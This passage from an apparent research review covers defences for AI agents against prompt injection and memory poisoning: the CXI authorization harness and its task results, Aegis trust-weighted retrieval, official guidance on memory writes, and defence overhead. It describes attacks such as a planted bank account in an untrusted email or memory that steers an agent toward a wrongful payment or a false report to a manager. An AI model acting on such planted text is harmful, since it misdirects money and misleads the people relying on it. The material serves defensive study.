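where *m* is the complete description of the action. The harness can admit the action only if its protected fields, its effects and the call itself all have permission, and each permission must refer to the same *m*. It refuses the call if any permission is missing or out of date.

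CXI tracks what influenced a value as well as where its characters came from. If an untrusted email led the model to choose a payment tool, CXI treats the choice as untrusted, even if the tool's name came from a trusted list. Harnesses cannot observe this influence inside a commercial model, so CXI instead uses code, or a separate model call that receives only trusted text and validated values, to fill in the protected fields.

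### Results and cost

In 192 constructed cases, a format check alone let an unauthorized action run every time. CXI let none run and admitted all legitimate actions. A format check can confirm that a payment's approval field contains the word "approved", but not who approved the payment.

Santos-Grueiro also gave agents 400 programming tasks, with these results:

| Outcome | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Completed safely | 231 (58%) |
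| The harness could not parse the model's output | 73 (18%) |
| The proposed change received no authorization | 61 (15%) |
| The change ran but did not complete the task | 35 (9%) |

No unauthorized field, effect or call got through, largely because the harness is designed to block whatever its policy does not permit. The result shows that the software enforced the policy, but it does not show whether the policy was right.

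The number of tasks lost to CXI is harder to determine, because the paper does not report how many of the 400 the same agents would complete without it. The 61 refusals are the most direct losses, although some of those changes may have deserved refusal. CXI's strict format may have caused some of the 73 parsing failures, and the agents would have failed some tasks anyway. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks, agents safely completed 199 of 720 runs, but that total combines six test conditions, so it is not CXI's own completion rate.

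Writing the policy also takes work and can go wrong. The policies for 24 tools covered 149 fields, 85 of them protected. An initial audit found 18 problems, half of them serious, including unprotected fields and overly broad permissions. The guarantee also fails if the agent can reach a tool without passing through the check.

Putting the policy in the prompt made open-weight models propose unauthorized fields less often, but it could not replace enforcement. In one set of 300 attack cases, the models proposed an unauthorized field 196 times without the policy and 67 times with it.

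### A safe action and a false report

CXI can stop a planted account number from triggering a payment, but the agent can still report that the supplier has changed banks, because the rule allows unverified text to inform an answer. If a manager believes the report and makes the payment by hand, the money goes to the wrong account even though no tool call has broken the policy.

It also doesn't catch false data from a trusted source, such as the outdated stock count, or a validated value that is wrong, such as an order number that exists but belongs to a different invoice. Santos-Grueiro treats the quality of an agent's work as a separate problem. Of 40 representative tasks that passed every check, 11 still needed a person to review the result.

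To protect answers, a developer can try to reduce the influence of untrusted records at retrieval. Karunanidhi's tests show how difficult this is. Aegis ranks records by a weighted sum that includes similarity to the question and trust in the source. With other factors equal, an untrusted record outranks one from the user's own conversation if its advantage in similarity exceeds

0.7 × *w*ₜ / *w*ₛ

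where *w*ₜ is the weight given to trust, *w*ₛ is the weight given to similarity, and 0.7 is the difference in trust between the two records. At the default weights of 0.15 and 0.60, the threshold is 0.175. The false records had an advantage of about 0.32, so they still ranked highly, and accuracy was 31.7%, compared with 30.0% when the ranking ignored trust.

Weights of 0.35 and 0.45 raised the threshold to 0.544 and accuracy to 47.5%. But in another test, which had no false records and whose true answers came from untrusted sources, the higher trust weight lowered accuracy from 85.8% to 4.2%, because the system never retrieved a record that contained an answer. Karunanidhi suggests limiting the share of retrieved text from untrusted sources instead of lowering that text's score, but has not tested this.

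### Published guidance on memory writes

In May 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the US National Security Agency, and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK jointly issued guidance on adopting AI agents (CISA, 2026). Two large cloud providers give more specific advice about memory. Microsoft (2026) published its principles in June, along with a description of how Microsoft 365 Copilot handles memories. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, gives its advice in *AGENTSEC01-BP02 Validate and sanitize memory inputs*.

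| | Microsoft | AWS |
|---|---|---|
| Checks before a write | Injection filters, and whether an explicit write fits what the user wanted | Format, injection and banned content, and consistency with the current task |
| Source of the record | Every memory should carry it | Kept with doubtful inputs that await review |
| Suspicious content | Copilot's filters remove it | Block clear cases and send doubtful ones to a person |
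| After the write | Recheck relevance, age and tampering at retrieval, and log every change | Check again before memories are merged |

AWS is more explicit about which inputs to check. It warns developers not to validate only what users type, because tool outputs, messages from other agents and merged memories also reach the store. Microsoft puts more weight on what happens after records are stored, which matters because *MemPoison (2026)* found that checks on individual records miss harm that appears only when an agent retrieves several together or when a later event triggers one. Microsoft also advises enforcing limits on memory access outside the model, arguing that "prompting alone is not a reliable security boundary".

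None of the listed checks on writes tests whether a statement is true, so the planted bank account could pass all of them. Human review might catch it, but only if the record looks doubtful enough to trigger a review.

Checks of this kind seem to add little overhead and have little effect on accuracy in ordinary use. In *The Price of Safety*, Bhowmik (2026) ran four defences on long conversations that contained no attacks. Together they increased the number of tokens by 4.5%, and none produced a detectable loss of accuracy, although the test could have missed a loss of a few percentage points. One defence had a model judge each retrieved memory and drop any that seemed untrustworthy. It dropped at least one memory for 14.9% of questions, and a reviewer who examined 50 of the dropped memories found only 2 that contained anything to justify dropping them.
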